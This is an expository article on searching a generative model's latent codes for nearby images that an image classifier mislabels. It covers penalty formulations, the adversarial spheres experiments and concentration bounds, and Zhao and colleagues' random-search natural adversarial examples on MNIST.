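# Searching a generative model for nearby images that a classifier mislabels

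## The search problem: nearest errors, generators, penalties and budgets

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns an image one label from a fixed list. Good classifiers label nearly every image in a test set correctly. Yet most of those images have another image nearby that looks the same to a person but that the classifier mislabels, called an adversarial example. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have written many programs to search for adversarial examples, partly for security and partly because they disagreed about why such images exist.

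Most of these programs change pixels freely. They usually find the original photograph with a faint pattern of noise laid over it, which no camera would record. Another group of searches uses a generative model, a network trained to produce images that resemble its training data. These searches consider only images the model can make, and look for the misclassified image closest to the original. The method has no settled name and no single founding paper, but its versions share a formula, which requires a few definitions.

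### The error set and the distance to it

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) describes a classifier's mistakes with one set and two numbers. The error set E contains every input on which the classifier's label differs from the true label. μ(E) is the probability that an image drawn at random from the data falls in E, so a classifier that errs on one image in a thousand has μ(E) = 0.001. d(x, E) is the distance from an image x to the nearest point of E. Adversarial examples are puzzling because d(x, E) tends to be small for most images even when the classifier is accurate and μ(E) is therefore small. On some data, μ(E) provably limits how large d(x, E) can be on average.

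Distance here usually means Euclidean (L2) distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between two images' pixel values. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of these values. Changing all of them by 0.01 moves the image about 0.55, and so does changing just one by 0.55. A person would see these two changes quite differently, so some researchers prefer distances fitted to human judgements, such as LPIPS.

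Nobody can compute d(x, E) exactly for a large network. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) notes that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that stays manageable as the problem grows. Exact solvers exist for some kinds of network, but they require too much computation for large, normally trained ones. Like nearly everyone else, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) therefore searched for errors and reported the nearest one they could find, in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. This distance is an upper limit on d(x, E), since the search may have missed a closer error.

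### Generators, codes and inversion

A generator G is a trained network that turns a short list of numbers z, the latent code, into an image G(z) described by many more numbers. *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models* (Bora, Jalal and colleagues, 2017) uses one generator, trained on handwritten digits, that turns 20 numbers into 784 pixel values, and another, for faces, that turns 100 numbers into 12,288. The generator can be part of a generative adversarial network (GAN), where it is trained to produce images that a second network, trained to tell real images from fakes, classifies as real. It can also be the decoding half of an autoencoder, which compresses images into codes and reconstructs them, or a diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise in stages.

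The range of G is the set of all images it can produce. Because G takes only 20 numbers as input, its range is a curved surface of at most 20 dimensions in the 784-dimensional space of pixel values, and almost every possible arrangement of pixels lies off it. Researchers often picture real images as lying on a similar surface, called the data manifold. They call a search "on-manifold" if it stays on that surface or on a generator's approximation of it.

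Starting from a given image x requires a code for it. Finding that code is called inversion, and *GAN Inversion* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines it as finding the z that minimises the distance between G(z) and x. A second network, called an encoder, can be trained to guess the code in a single pass. Gradient descent instead starts from an initial code and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that reduces the distance fastest. This is slower but usually reproduces the image more faithfully. Hybrid methods use gradient descent to refine the encoder's guess. Because the problem is non-convex, the distance can have several local minima, and gradient descent may settle in one that is not the lowest.

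Inversion can fail in two ways, which *One-bit Compressed Sensing using Generative Models* (2025) treats as separate terms of an error bound. The generator's range may not contain the target, so that even the best code leaves a gap, or it may contain a good match that gradient descent misses. Allowing a wider region of codes shrinks the gap, since the generator can then make more images, but it also enlarges the region to search.

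The search for a nearby error can now be written down:

minimise ‖G(z) − x‖ over z, subject to G(z) ∈ E.

The double bars stand for pixel distance. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, use almost exactly this expression for an original image made by the generator, and compare it with the ordinary problem, in which every pixel may change. The restricted distance is never smaller than the unrestricted one, because the unrestricted search also includes every generated image. If the original is a real photograph outside the generator's range, the restricted distance also includes the inversion gap, which does not depend on the classifier.

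Mathematicians call finding the nearest member of a set to a given point "projection", so finding the nearest error is "projection onto the error set". Inversion is also a projection, onto the range of the generator, and papers use the word for both. Fawzi and colleagues use both within a few pages. They project onto the range to strengthen a classifier, replacing each incoming image with the nearest generated one and classifying that instead. This projection ignores the classifier's answers, whereas a search for errors is guided by them. A search that starts from a photograph often projects it onto the range first and then looks for errors. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), for instance, encodes the image with the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, then alters the code to raise a classifier's loss and decodes the result.

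Some searches keep the code close to its starting value without constraining the pixel distance. This changes the problem and its answer, because a step of fixed length in the code can change many pixels in one direction and hardly any in another.

### A label flip is not yet an error

Checking the constraint G(z) ∈ E requires the true label of a newly generated image, which no one has labelled. Most searches instead check whether the classifier's prediction has changed, which is easier.

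Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, distinguish the definitions that different papers had used. Write h for the classifier, c for the true label, x for the original and x′ for the new image. A search may look for an x′ where h(x′) differs from h(x), the classifier's earlier answer; from c(x), the true label of the original; or from c(x′), the true label of the new image. The third condition defines the error set. A difference from h(x) is a label flip, which is an error if the classifier was right about the original and the true label did not change. A difference from c(x) is an error if the true label did not change. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) explains that papers avoid the error-set definition because labels for the new points are usually missing.

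For tiny pixel changes the assumption about the true label is fairly safe. A picture of a 3 with invisible noise on it is still a 3, and Ford and colleagues simply assume as much. With a generator I would not be so relaxed about it,

 because the generator can make genuine 8s as well as genuine 3s. Move the code far enough and the 3 becomes an 8. If the classifier then answers "8", its label has flipped and it is perfectly correct.

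*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) argues on these grounds that a change which alters the true label should not count as adversarial. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) includes the requirement of an unchanged true label in its definition. The definition also requires the new image to stay within the classifier's domain, because the classifier isn't meant to label anything else. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) adds a value, 0, to the true labelling for inputs that show nothing relevant.

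Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, measured how much this matters on images whose true label a computer can work out. Their generator draws a curve from a code, and the label records whether the curve crosses itself. They trained a classifier on 66 million such drawings, to 98.75% accuracy, and then attacked it by moving the codes, recomputing the true label after every attack. The most damaging of the nine attack sizes they tried, 0.075 in code distance, lowered accuracy only to 94.8%. Larger moves did less harm because they changed the true label more often and could produce curves that were easier to classify than the originals. Counting every change in the classifier's prediction as an error would have included the cases where it correctly followed a change in the true label.

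So a label flip needs further evidence before it counts as an error. The classifier must have labelled the original correctly, which is easy to check. Someone must also show that the new image still belongs to the original's class, a condition known as label preservation. Kindermans and Staats could compute this, while others ask people to judge the images. An easier method uses a generator that takes the desired class as an input. *ATLAS-AL* (2026) generates images of a chosen source class and looks for those that the classifier assigns to a chosen target class. It treats the requested class as the true label, so its results are only as reliable as the generator is at producing images of that class.

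Fawzi and colleagues deliberately omit the check. They state that they are measuring the distance to a change in the classifier's answer, which doesn't require a true label. Their distances are distances to errors only if the two assumptions are restored.

### From constraint to penalty

It is easy to keep an image within a given distance of the original, because an image that moves too far can be moved straight back to the limit. No comparable method keeps the image misclassified, because the region of misclassified images has no simple shape. Gradient descent also can't work from a right-or-wrong result alone, since that result provides no slope to follow.

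The usual remedy replaces the yes-or-no condition with a number. A classifier computes a score for each label and picks the highest. Let m be the score of the original's label minus the best score among the others. While m is positive the classifier keeps its answer, and once m falls below zero the answer has changed. The search then minimises a single penalty objective:

‖G(z) − x‖² + λ · max(0, m(G(z))).

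The second term penalises any remaining margin and vanishes once the label flips. The multiplier λ sets the weight of this penalty. Without the generator, this is essentially the widely used attack that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2017. *A Perceptual Distortion Reduction Framework* (2021) swaps the roles, maximising the classification loss and penalising image quality below a threshold. It looks for a high-loss error within a limit, so the distance it returns is a poor guide to where the nearest error lies.

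The weight λ is hard to choose. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) explain in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* that if the weight is too small, the search finds no error, and if it is too large, the search finds an error farther away than necessary. When they ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the best weight for each image ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. Any single fixed λ will therefore be badly wrong for some images. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also warns that penalty methods do not guarantee a result that satisfies the original constraint.

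One solution is to repeat the whole search with different penalty weights and keep the best result. This works, but it is slow. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the Carlini–Wagner attack took over 35 hours, while a method without a penalty, by Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, took under ten minutes.

Another way is to adjust the multiplier λ during the search, raising it when the image is still correctly classified and lowering it when it is not. In *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020) update λ at every step of a search with a fixed number of steps. Without smoothing, λ changed abruptly, and each jump moved the image farther from the original. Averaging λ over recent steps reduced the final distance for one MNIST digit from 2.13 to 1.71. Their method belongs to a family that combines a multiplier with a squared penalty. According to *Constrained Adversarial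 Perturbation* (2025), the family's main advantage is that the constraint can be met without the penalty weight growing without limit.

### Budgets and failed searches

A search's step budget is the number of steps it may take before its operator declares a failure. A search that can only submit images and read the classifier's answers has a query budget instead. The stopping rule also affects the distance to the errors found. Gilmer and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 steps, but stopped at the first error when they wanted a near one, because continuing could take the search far from its starting point.

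An error that the search finds can be inspected and its distance measured, but a failed search can have many causes besides the absence of errors. The multiplier may have been too small, or the search may have run out of steps. Gradient descent may have stopped in a valley that contains no error while the next valley has several. Limits on the search can also hide errors. *ATLAS-AL* confines its codes to a box around the generator's average code, and Ford and colleagues capped one of their searches at distance 1, so no distance measured in that experiment could exceed 1. The generator may also be unable to make a mislabeled image that does exist. Gilmer and colleagues, whose search found no errors on some of their simpler problems, state that this does not imply there were none.

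### A worked example

A two-pixel "image" is enough to show most of this. Let the generator be G(z) = (z, z²), whose range is a parabola in the plane, and let the original have code 0, so it sits at (0, 0). The true label is A wherever the first coordinate is below 2, but the classifier assigns A only where it is below 1. The error set is therefore the vertical strip where the first coordinate is at least 1 and below 2.

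The nearest error in the whole plane is (1, 0), at distance 1, but it is not on the parabola. The nearest error that the generator can make is (1, 1), at distance √2, or about 1.41. Projecting onto the error set and then onto the generator's range does not find this point. The first projection gives (1, 0), and the second gives roughly (0.59, 0.35), which the classifier labels correctly.

Now the penalty. The squared distance from the original is z² + z⁴, and the remaining margin is 1 − z, so the search minimises

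z² + z⁴ + λ · max(0, 1 − z).

Below z = 1, the distance term pulls the code back towards 0 with force 2z + 4z³, while the penalty pushes it forward with constant force λ. With λ = 3, the forces balance at z ≈ 0.73, where the classifier still labels the image A. Extra steps won't help, because the objective is lower there (1.63) than at the nearest error (2). At z = 1 the backward pull is 2 + 4 = 6, so any λ of 6 or more puts the minimum at the nearest error, z = 1.

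That threshold is a case of a general theorem, which Burke (1991) credits to Clarke in *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization*. If the objective never changes faster than some rate, the solution of the constrained problem also minimizes the objective plus a weighted distance to the permitted region, for any finite weight at least as large as that rate. For a real classifier, nobody knows the rate in advance, and it differs from image to image.

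With a squared penalty, no finite weight brings the search all the way to z = 1. The penalty 5·(1 − z)² stops it at z ≈ 0.71, a weight of 50 at 0.95, and a weight of 500 at 0.994. Adding a term μ·(1 − z) with an adjustable multiplier μ fixes this. The squared term stays at weight 5, μ starts at zero, and each complete minimisation is followed by raising μ by 10 times the remaining margin. μ rises to 2.87, 4.27 and 5.02 on its way to 6, and the code z approaches 1.

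A correct minimum still has to be reached. Take the plain penalty again, start at z = 0, and let each step of gradient descent move the code by 0.01 times the slope. The outcome depends heavily on λ:

| λ | Minimum of the objective | First label flip | What the search has found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | z ≈ 0.73 | never | nothing |
| 10 | z = 1 | step 13, at z ≈ 1.01 | an error at distance 1.43 |
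| 150 | z = 1 | step 1, at z = 1.5 | an error at distance 2.70 |
| 250 | z = 1 | step 1, at z = 2.5 | a label flip that is not an error |

With λ = 250, the first step overshoots the error set. The classifier's answer changes, but so does the true label, so a search that checks only whether the answer changed would wrongly report an error. With λ = 150, the search finds a real error, but it is nearly twice as far away as the nearest one.

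Even with the sensible setting λ = 10, the search can give a misleading result if its budget is too small. After 10 steps the code has reached z ≈ 0.86, and the classifier is still right. A search with a budget of 10 steps would therefore find no error, although three more steps would reach one.

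## Two concentric spheres: a search where the true answer is known

For photographs, nobody knows exactly where the data manifold lies or how far away the nearest error is. Gilmer and colleagues avoided both problems by inventing data that one short formula describes completely. They first presented the work at a 2018 workshop as *Adversarial Spheres*, and many later papers cite it under that title.

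### The data and the manifold attack

Each "image" is a list of 500 numbers, or a point in 500-dimensional space. Half the points lie on a sphere of radius 1 around the origin and half on a sphere of radius 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. The true label therefore depends only on the point's distance from the origin. To make a new point, one draws 500 numbers from a normal distribution, divides each by the distance of the resulting point from the origin, and multiplies by 1.3 if the point should be on the outer sphere. This procedure serves as the generator, and it has no inversion gap because it can produce every point on the two spheres and no others.

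The search, which Gilmer and colleagues call the manifold attack, starts from a point on one of the spheres and proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
2. Move the point in that direction, with a step size of 0.01.
3. Rescale the point to its original length, which puts it back on its sphere.
4. Stop if the classifier now gives the wrong label. Otherwise repeat, up to 1,000 times.

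Rescaling also preserves the true label, so if the classifier was right about the starting point, any change in the predicted label is an error, and a person doesn't have to check the result.

The search finds nearby errors only because it starts at the original point and stops at the first mistake. Its steps don't minimise distance, and there is no multiplier to tune. Gilmer and colleagues let it run for all 1,000 steps when they wanted worst cases, the points that the classifier gets most badly wrong. Even with the early stop, the distance it finds is only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error, because the direction in which the loss rises fastest may not be the shortest way to an error.

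Keeping the search on the sphere matters because the two spheres are only 0.3 apart. A perfect classifier with its boundary halfway between them changes its answer when any point on the inner sphere moves 0.15 straight outward. A search that could leave the sphere would easily find this change, but there are no data between the spheres, and points there have no true label.

### Rare errors close to almost every point

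Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points. It made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere. The manifold attack still found errors, at a mean distance of 0.18 (about 10 degrees around the centre) from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

Two-dimensional slices through the space show how random testing missed these errors. In a randomly chosen slice, the network's boundary is almost a perfect circle between the spheres. In a slice through a worst-case error, the boundary is badly warped, and the network confidently assigns to the inner sphere some points that lie at more than twice its radius. In a slice through two such errors, the network misclassifies the entire outer circle. Such slices make up a tiny part of a 500-dimensional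 sphere.

The effect depends on the dimension. Gilmer and colleagues repeated the training in 10, 20 and so on up to 100 dimensions, running the search from 100 random points for each. Below 100 dimensions, the networks improved until the search failed from every starting point. At 100 dimensions, the mean distance levelled off at about 0.7, compared with 0.18 at 500 dimensions.

A failed search does not prove that there are no errors, but for one kind of network Gilmer and colleagues could settle the matter without searching. This network squares the values in its hidden layer, and its decision depends on a sum

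α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²,

where the z's are the point's coordinates after a rotation and the α's are coefficients fixed by training. The network answers "inner" when the sum is below 1. On the inner sphere the squared coordinates add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of the coefficients. If any coefficient is above 1, a point that puts enough weight on it is an error. A similar argument for the outer sphere shows that the network is perfect exactly when all 500 coefficients lie between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1.

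With unlimited training data, all 500 coefficients ended up in that range, so the network had no errors anywhere. With a million training points, the network again made no mistakes on 20 million random samples, even though 325 of its 500 coefficients were out of range. Gilmer and colleagues estimate its error rate at about 10⁻²⁰. (A figure caption for the same experiment gives 394 coefficients and 10⁻¹¹.) A random point spreads its weight over all the coefficients, so those that are too high and those that are too low cancel out, but an attack can shift the weight onto the ones that are too high.

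Training does not reliably fix this. When Gilmer and colleagues started from a network with every coefficient in range, further training kept lowering the average loss, but errors appeared within 1,000 steps. The training objective is the average loss, which can fall while the loss on the worst inputs rises.

### Why even a few errors must be near

These results leave open whether the networks placed their errors unusually badly. Gilmer and colleagues prove that they had little choice. For any error set on the inner sphere, whatever classifier produced it, the mean distance d(E) from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

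Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E)) / √n.

Here n is the dimension, and Φ⁻¹(p) is how many standard deviations above the mean a value must be for a share p of a normal distribution to fall below it. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33.

The proof starts from a 1977 theorem by Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman. They showed that a cap, the piece of a sphere that a flat cut slices off, is farther from a random point on average than any other set covering the same share of the sphere. The errors are therefore farthest away on average when they form a single cap, so the proof only has to work out the distance to a cap.

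In three dimensions, a cap around the pole that covers 1% of a sphere of radius 1 starts at height 0.98 above the equator. In 500 dimensions, the height of a random point is close to normally distributed, with standard deviation 1/√500, or about 0.045. A cap containing 1% of the points therefore starts 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of only 0.10. Nearly all points lie close to the equator, so a typical point has to move about 0.10 to reach the cap.

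The formula gives these limits on the mean distance to an error:

| Error rate | 100 dimensions | 500 dimensions | 10,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.023 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.037 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.048 |

In 500 dimensions, doubling the distance from 0.10 to 0.20 requires cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to roughly one in a million. The limit does not apply to a classifier with no errors, such as the squaring network trained on unlimited data.

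Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks to see how close they come to the limit. They combined three designs, from the squaring network to an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters, with five training-set sizes, and trained each combination from four random starts. At several points during training, they estimated the error rate from a million random points, and the mean distance to the nearest error by running the manifold attack from 100 points with a smaller step size of 0.001. The mean distance was always close to the limit for the observed error rate, whatever the design, so the errors were about as far away as they could be at that error rate.

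This comparison also tests the search, a check that no search on photographs has. The theorem sets an upper limit on the true distance to the nearest error, so a search that returned much larger distances would have missed nearer errors. A few results landed slightly above the limit, which Gilmer and colleagues attribute to noise, including the search sometimes missing the closest error.

The comparison leaves out the most accurate networks because their error rates are too low to measure with a million samples. The network with errors at a mean distance of 0.18 is one of these. If its error rate is one in ten million, the formula allows a mean distance of up to 0.23, and a lower rate would allow more. Its errors are therefore somewhat nearer than the formula requires.

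### From spheres to digits and noisy photographs

If images behaved like the spheres, the only way to move errors farther away would be to make fewer of them. Fawzi and colleagues prove a related limit for data that a generator makes from normally distributed codes, but no such formula is available for real images. Gilmer and colleagues therefore looked for a counterexample in the handwritten digits of MNIST.

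They built an imaginary error set from a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat cut. On the sphere all directions are alike, so it doesn't matter which way the cut faces. Digits vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. Gilmer and colleagues placed the cut across the direction of greatest variation, so that 1% of the training images fell beyond it. They also tried a direction of little variation, and compared both half-spaces with actual networks:

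| Error set on MNIST | Error rate | Mean distance to an error |
|---|---|---|
| Half-space, direction of greatest variation | 1% | 6.59 |
| Half-space, direction of little variation | 0.01% | 0.084 |
| Ordinary network | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| Adversarially trained network | 1.4% | 5.0 |

The half-space with a hundredth of the errors is almost 80 times closer, so on these data the error rate alone is a poor guide to the distance. No classifier is known to have the 6.59 half-space as its error set. But because that half-space exists, no theorem can show that a 1% error set must be closer than 6.59 on average without also assuming something about the classifier. The distance to a half-space is exact, while the networks' distance of 1.3 is an upper limit from a search, so the true gap could be wider than these figures suggest but not narrower.

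The last row is stronger evidence against the simple claim because it describes a real network. That network had adversarial training, which means it was trained on the nearby errors that a search found for it. It makes twice as many mistakes as the ordinary network, yet its errors are nearly four times as far away. Gilmer and colleagues expect the true distance to its errors to be somewhat below 5.0, but accept that the training moved them farther away.

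Ford and colleagues, who included Gilmer, tried a different measure of error. Instead of counting mistakes on clean images, they added random noise to an image and counted how often the classifier got the noisy copies wrong. Suppose that the noise changes each pixel value independently with standard deviation σ, that a share μ of the noisy copies are errors, and that the error set is a half-space. The distance from the clean image to the nearest error is then exactly

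d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the formula gives a distance of 0.23. This does not depend on the dimension n, but the noise typically moves an image by σ√n, which is 5.54 for a colour image with 3,072 pixel values. A classifier that mislabels 1% of these visibly noisy images therefore also has an error about 24 times closer to the original image, where the change is hard to see.

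A neural network's error set isn't a half-space, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula fits. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, then searched for the error nearest to the clean image. Most images from the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photo collections fell close to the predicted line. An adversarially trained network departed from it the most, with errors farther away than predicted.

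Single images can depart much further from the formula's prediction. For one ImageNet picture of a panda, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest poodle error is at distance 0.246, and a search aimed at that label found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

For noisy copies, a theorem about normal distributions, closely related to the one about caps, guarantees that the median distance to an error is at most −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ), whatever the shape of the error set. The median distance was close to this limit for all five networks that Ford and colleagues measured. Extending the result to clean photographs still depends on the half-space approximation. Ford and colleagues report one clear exception, an adversarially trained MNIST network that resisted small changes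 better but handled noise no better. All these searches could also change pixels freely, so they don't measure distances to errors that a generator could make.

### Later tests of the claim

The mathematics of the spheres remains valid, but researchers have largely rejected it as an explanation for errors near photographs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, restates the sphere bound and concludes that the bound probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

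Much of the evidence comes from better versions of the half-space experiment. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) looked for error sets that contain a required share of the images but have as few other images as possible within a given distance. On MNIST, 9.73% of test images lay in or within 3.16 of a half-space built by Gilmer's method. A set made from 20 balls reduced this to 4.15%. Both sets had an error rate of about 1%.

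Mahloujifar and colleagues also compared such sets with trained networks, this time limiting how much each pixel value could change. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255 of the full range, an adversarially trained network had a 12.70% error rate, and attacks succeeded on 52.96% of images. They found a set with a slightly higher error rate that only 29.21% of images could reach. On MNIST, the two figures were much closer, at 10.70% for the network and 8.28% for the set. They caution that a set with these properties may not correspond to any classifier that a training method could find.

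Half-spaces worked even better under the per-pixel limit. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021, *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*) chose the directions of their half-spaces to suit that limit. They estimated that an imperfect classifier could in principle protect more than 93% of CIFAR-10 images from any change within the limit, up from an earlier estimate of about 82%. They conclude that the geometry of the data is not the main cause of the vulnerability, at least on the image sets they tested.

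Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, explain when results of this kind don't apply. They prove that a robust classifier exists if each class occupies its own small region and the regions are well separated. Even on a sphere, a flat boundary can separate two classes robustly, as in their example where one class lies within 0.1 of a single point and the other spreads over the rest. This doesn't contradict Gilmer's theorem, which assumes that the points cover the sphere evenly.

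Real images look more like the clustered case. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, measured how much of the pixel space each class occupies in three image collections. The share was so small that a standard impossibility theorem gave a probability below zero, which is uninformative. Dimension still seemed to matter. They trained 192 networks on the same pictures at different resolutions and compared the most robust network at each resolution. Going from 64 to 400 pixels a side reduced the mean squared pixel change needed to fool the most robust network on 90% of images by a factor of roughly 6 to more than 20, depending on the collection.

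That result is a mean over pixels, so it does not reflect how many pixels there are. For the most robust network on food photographs, the Euclidean distance calculated from the figures rose from about 2.0 to 5.2 as the dimension increased. The errors came closer only relative to the size of the whole image, by a factor of about 2.4. Relative distance is the fair comparison with the spheres because their radius stays fixed. On the spheres, the same increase in dimension would bring errors 6.25 times closer at a constant error rate. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from the geometry of the data or from the design of the networks.

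Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, attribute adversarial examples to the networks. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they found that the set of all inputs the network confidently assigns to one class extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of a class vary in only about 10 to 20. A region that extends in so many dimensions passes close to almost every image. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions resisted attacks better, although this correlation does not establish which causes which.

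Their ordinary network also shows that a network can make fewer errors than another and still have errors closer to the test images. It mislabels only 5.22% of clean test images, yet attacks within 8/255 per pixel succeed on every image. The adversarially trained network that Mahloujifar and colleagues used for comparison mislabels more than twice as many clean images, but withstands attacks of the same size on 47% of them.

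## Random search around an image's code: natural adversarial examples

The search on the spheres needed an exact formula for the data and a classifier whose gradient it could follow, which are rarely available for real images. In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) replaced the formula with a GAN and the gradient with random sampling. Their search only submits images and reads the classifier's answers, so it also works on classifiers that have no gradient. They wanted to find misclassified images that could occur in ordinary use, such as a digit that somebody could have written, rather than a digit covered in noise.

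### Training the inverter

Zhao and colleagues used a Wasserstein GAN as their generator. This variant is easier to train because its second network, the critic, scores each image instead of classifying it as real or fake. They trained it on 60,000 MNIST digits, with codes of 64 numbers. For inversion, they trained a separate encoder, which they call the inverter I, by adding layers on top of the critic's last hidden layer.

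The inverter's training loss has two parts, averaged over real images x and random codes z:

‖G(I(x)) − x‖ + λ · ‖z − I(G(z))‖.

The first part takes a real image, estimates its code, generates an image from that code and measures how far the result is from the original. The second part starts with a random code, generates an image and measures how well the inverter recovers the code. Here λ is a weight fixed at 1, not a multiplier that changes during a search.

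With the first part alone, the inverter could return any code that reproduces the image, even one unlike the codes used to train the generator. The second part keeps the inverter's estimates close to the normal distribution of the training codes. This matters because the search samples codes around the estimate, and codes near an unusual one may not produce recognisable digits.

With h for the classifier, the search problem is:

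minimise ‖z − I(x)‖ over z, subject to h(G(z)) ≠ h(x).

Unlike the formula for the nearest error, this one measures distance between codes instead of images and accepts any label flip. It also compares the new label with the classifier's label for the real image, not for the inverter's copy. If the classifier already labels the copy differently, the search stops in its first round and reports a change close to zero, even though only the inversion gap caused the flip. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning the inverter's code improved the images their search returned.

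### Two random searches

The simpler algorithm, iterative stochastic search, works outwards from the image's code:

1. Compute the code I(x) and set the radius r to 0.
2. Draw 5,000 random codes whose distance from I(x) lies between r and r + 0.01.
3. Generate an image from each code and ask the classifier for its label.
4. If no label differs from the original's, raise r by 0.01 and go back to step 2. Otherwise, return the image with the closest code among those that changed the label.

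To reach a distance of 1.61, the search needs 161 rounds, or about 805,000 queries for a single image. It has no query budget, unlike many later searches that use only the classifier's outputs.

The second algorithm, hybrid shrinking search, starts with a wide range and narrows it:

1. Set a lower limit of 0 and a generous upper limit on the distance from I(x).
2. Draw random codes between the two limits. If any of them change the label, keep the closest, make its distance the new upper limit and reset the lower limit to 0. If none do, raise the lower limit to the midpoint.
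3. Repeat step 2 until the limits are less than 0.01 apart.
4. Sample the shell of thickness 0.01 just inside the upper limit. If a code there changes the label, keep the closest one and move the upper limit to it. If none does, move the upper limit inwards by 0.01.
5. Repeat step 4 until a set number of shells in a row have produced no label change, then return the closest code found.

Zhao and colleagues report that this was about four times faster, with similar results. It avoids the many rounds that the first algorithm runs close to the original code, where label changes are rare.

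Both algorithms give only an upper bound on the smallest change to the code that alters the label, because a round of 5,000 samples can miss closer codes that also alter it. If such codes fill a millionth of a shell, a round has a 99.5% chance of missing them all.

The overestimate can be large because most of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator. Suppose that the label changes across a flat boundary at a distance of 0.7 from the original code. Only about 1/90,000 of a 64-dimensional shell at a distance of 1.4 lies beyond that boundary. The first algorithm would typically search out to a distance of about 1.45 before it found a point there, and so would report about twice the true distance.

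A search that follows gradients wastes far fewer samples. Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020), in *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models*, computed gradients through the classifier and the generator together. They describe adding random noise to the code as "very sample-inefficient", and report that their search found visibly smaller changes than those Zhao and colleagues presented. But they used different generators and larger images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the search.

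### Results on handwritten digits

Zhao and colleagues ran the faster search on 100 MNIST test images, ten of each digit, against two classifiers. One was a random forest of five decision trees, which vote on the label. The other was LeNet, a small neural network from 1998.

| Classifier | Test accuracy | Mean code change | Share of images where it needed the larger change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 90.45% | 1.24 | 22% |
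| LeNet | 98.71% | 1.61 | 78% |

For scale, a random code of 64 normally distributed numbers has a length of about 8, and two such codes are about 11 apart.

They then trained 80 classifiers that differed in layer size, regularisation and amount of training data, and found a strong correlation between test accuracy and mean code change. In one series of networks with a single hidden layer, they raised the number of neurons from 2 to 1,024, and the mean code change followed a similar trend to the accuracy. They conclude that the search could help compare classifiers without labelled test data.

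That may well be right, but the correlation does not show that the images are errors. A perfect classifier changes its answer only where the true digit changes, so the search would have to reach another digit, whereas a poor classifier usually changes its answer sooner. Mean code change could therefore rise with accuracy even if every image found against the best classifiers showed a different digit from the original.

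Buzhinsky and colleagues trained a separate generator for each class, which provides a partial check. Searching the codes of a generator trained only on women's faces, for example, should produce only women's faces. The mean code change needed to flip the label (distance divided by the square root of the code's length) was 0.080 for one of their gender classifiers, with 95.0% accuracy, and 0.097 for another, with 97.5% accuracy. The link between accuracy and distance therefore doesn't depend entirely on images changing class. However, about half of the changed faces in this setting had visible flaws, so some of the label flips may reflect the generator's weaknesses rather than the classifier's.

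### The pilot study

Zhao and colleagues also asked people about 20 MNIST images, two of each digit, and collected 13 responses to each question. People judged 88% of the random forest's changed images to look handwritten, and 71% of LeNet's. When they compared the two changed versions of a digit, they chose the random forest's as closer to the original 87% of the time, which agrees with the code distances.

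People also compared the GAN's changes to fool LeNet with those of the fast gradient sign method, which shifts pixels by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the classifier's loss. In 78% of responses, they found the GAN's changes more natural. Zhao and colleagues warn elsewhere that the gradient method's images vary greatly with the size of the shift, so another setting might have changed the percentage.

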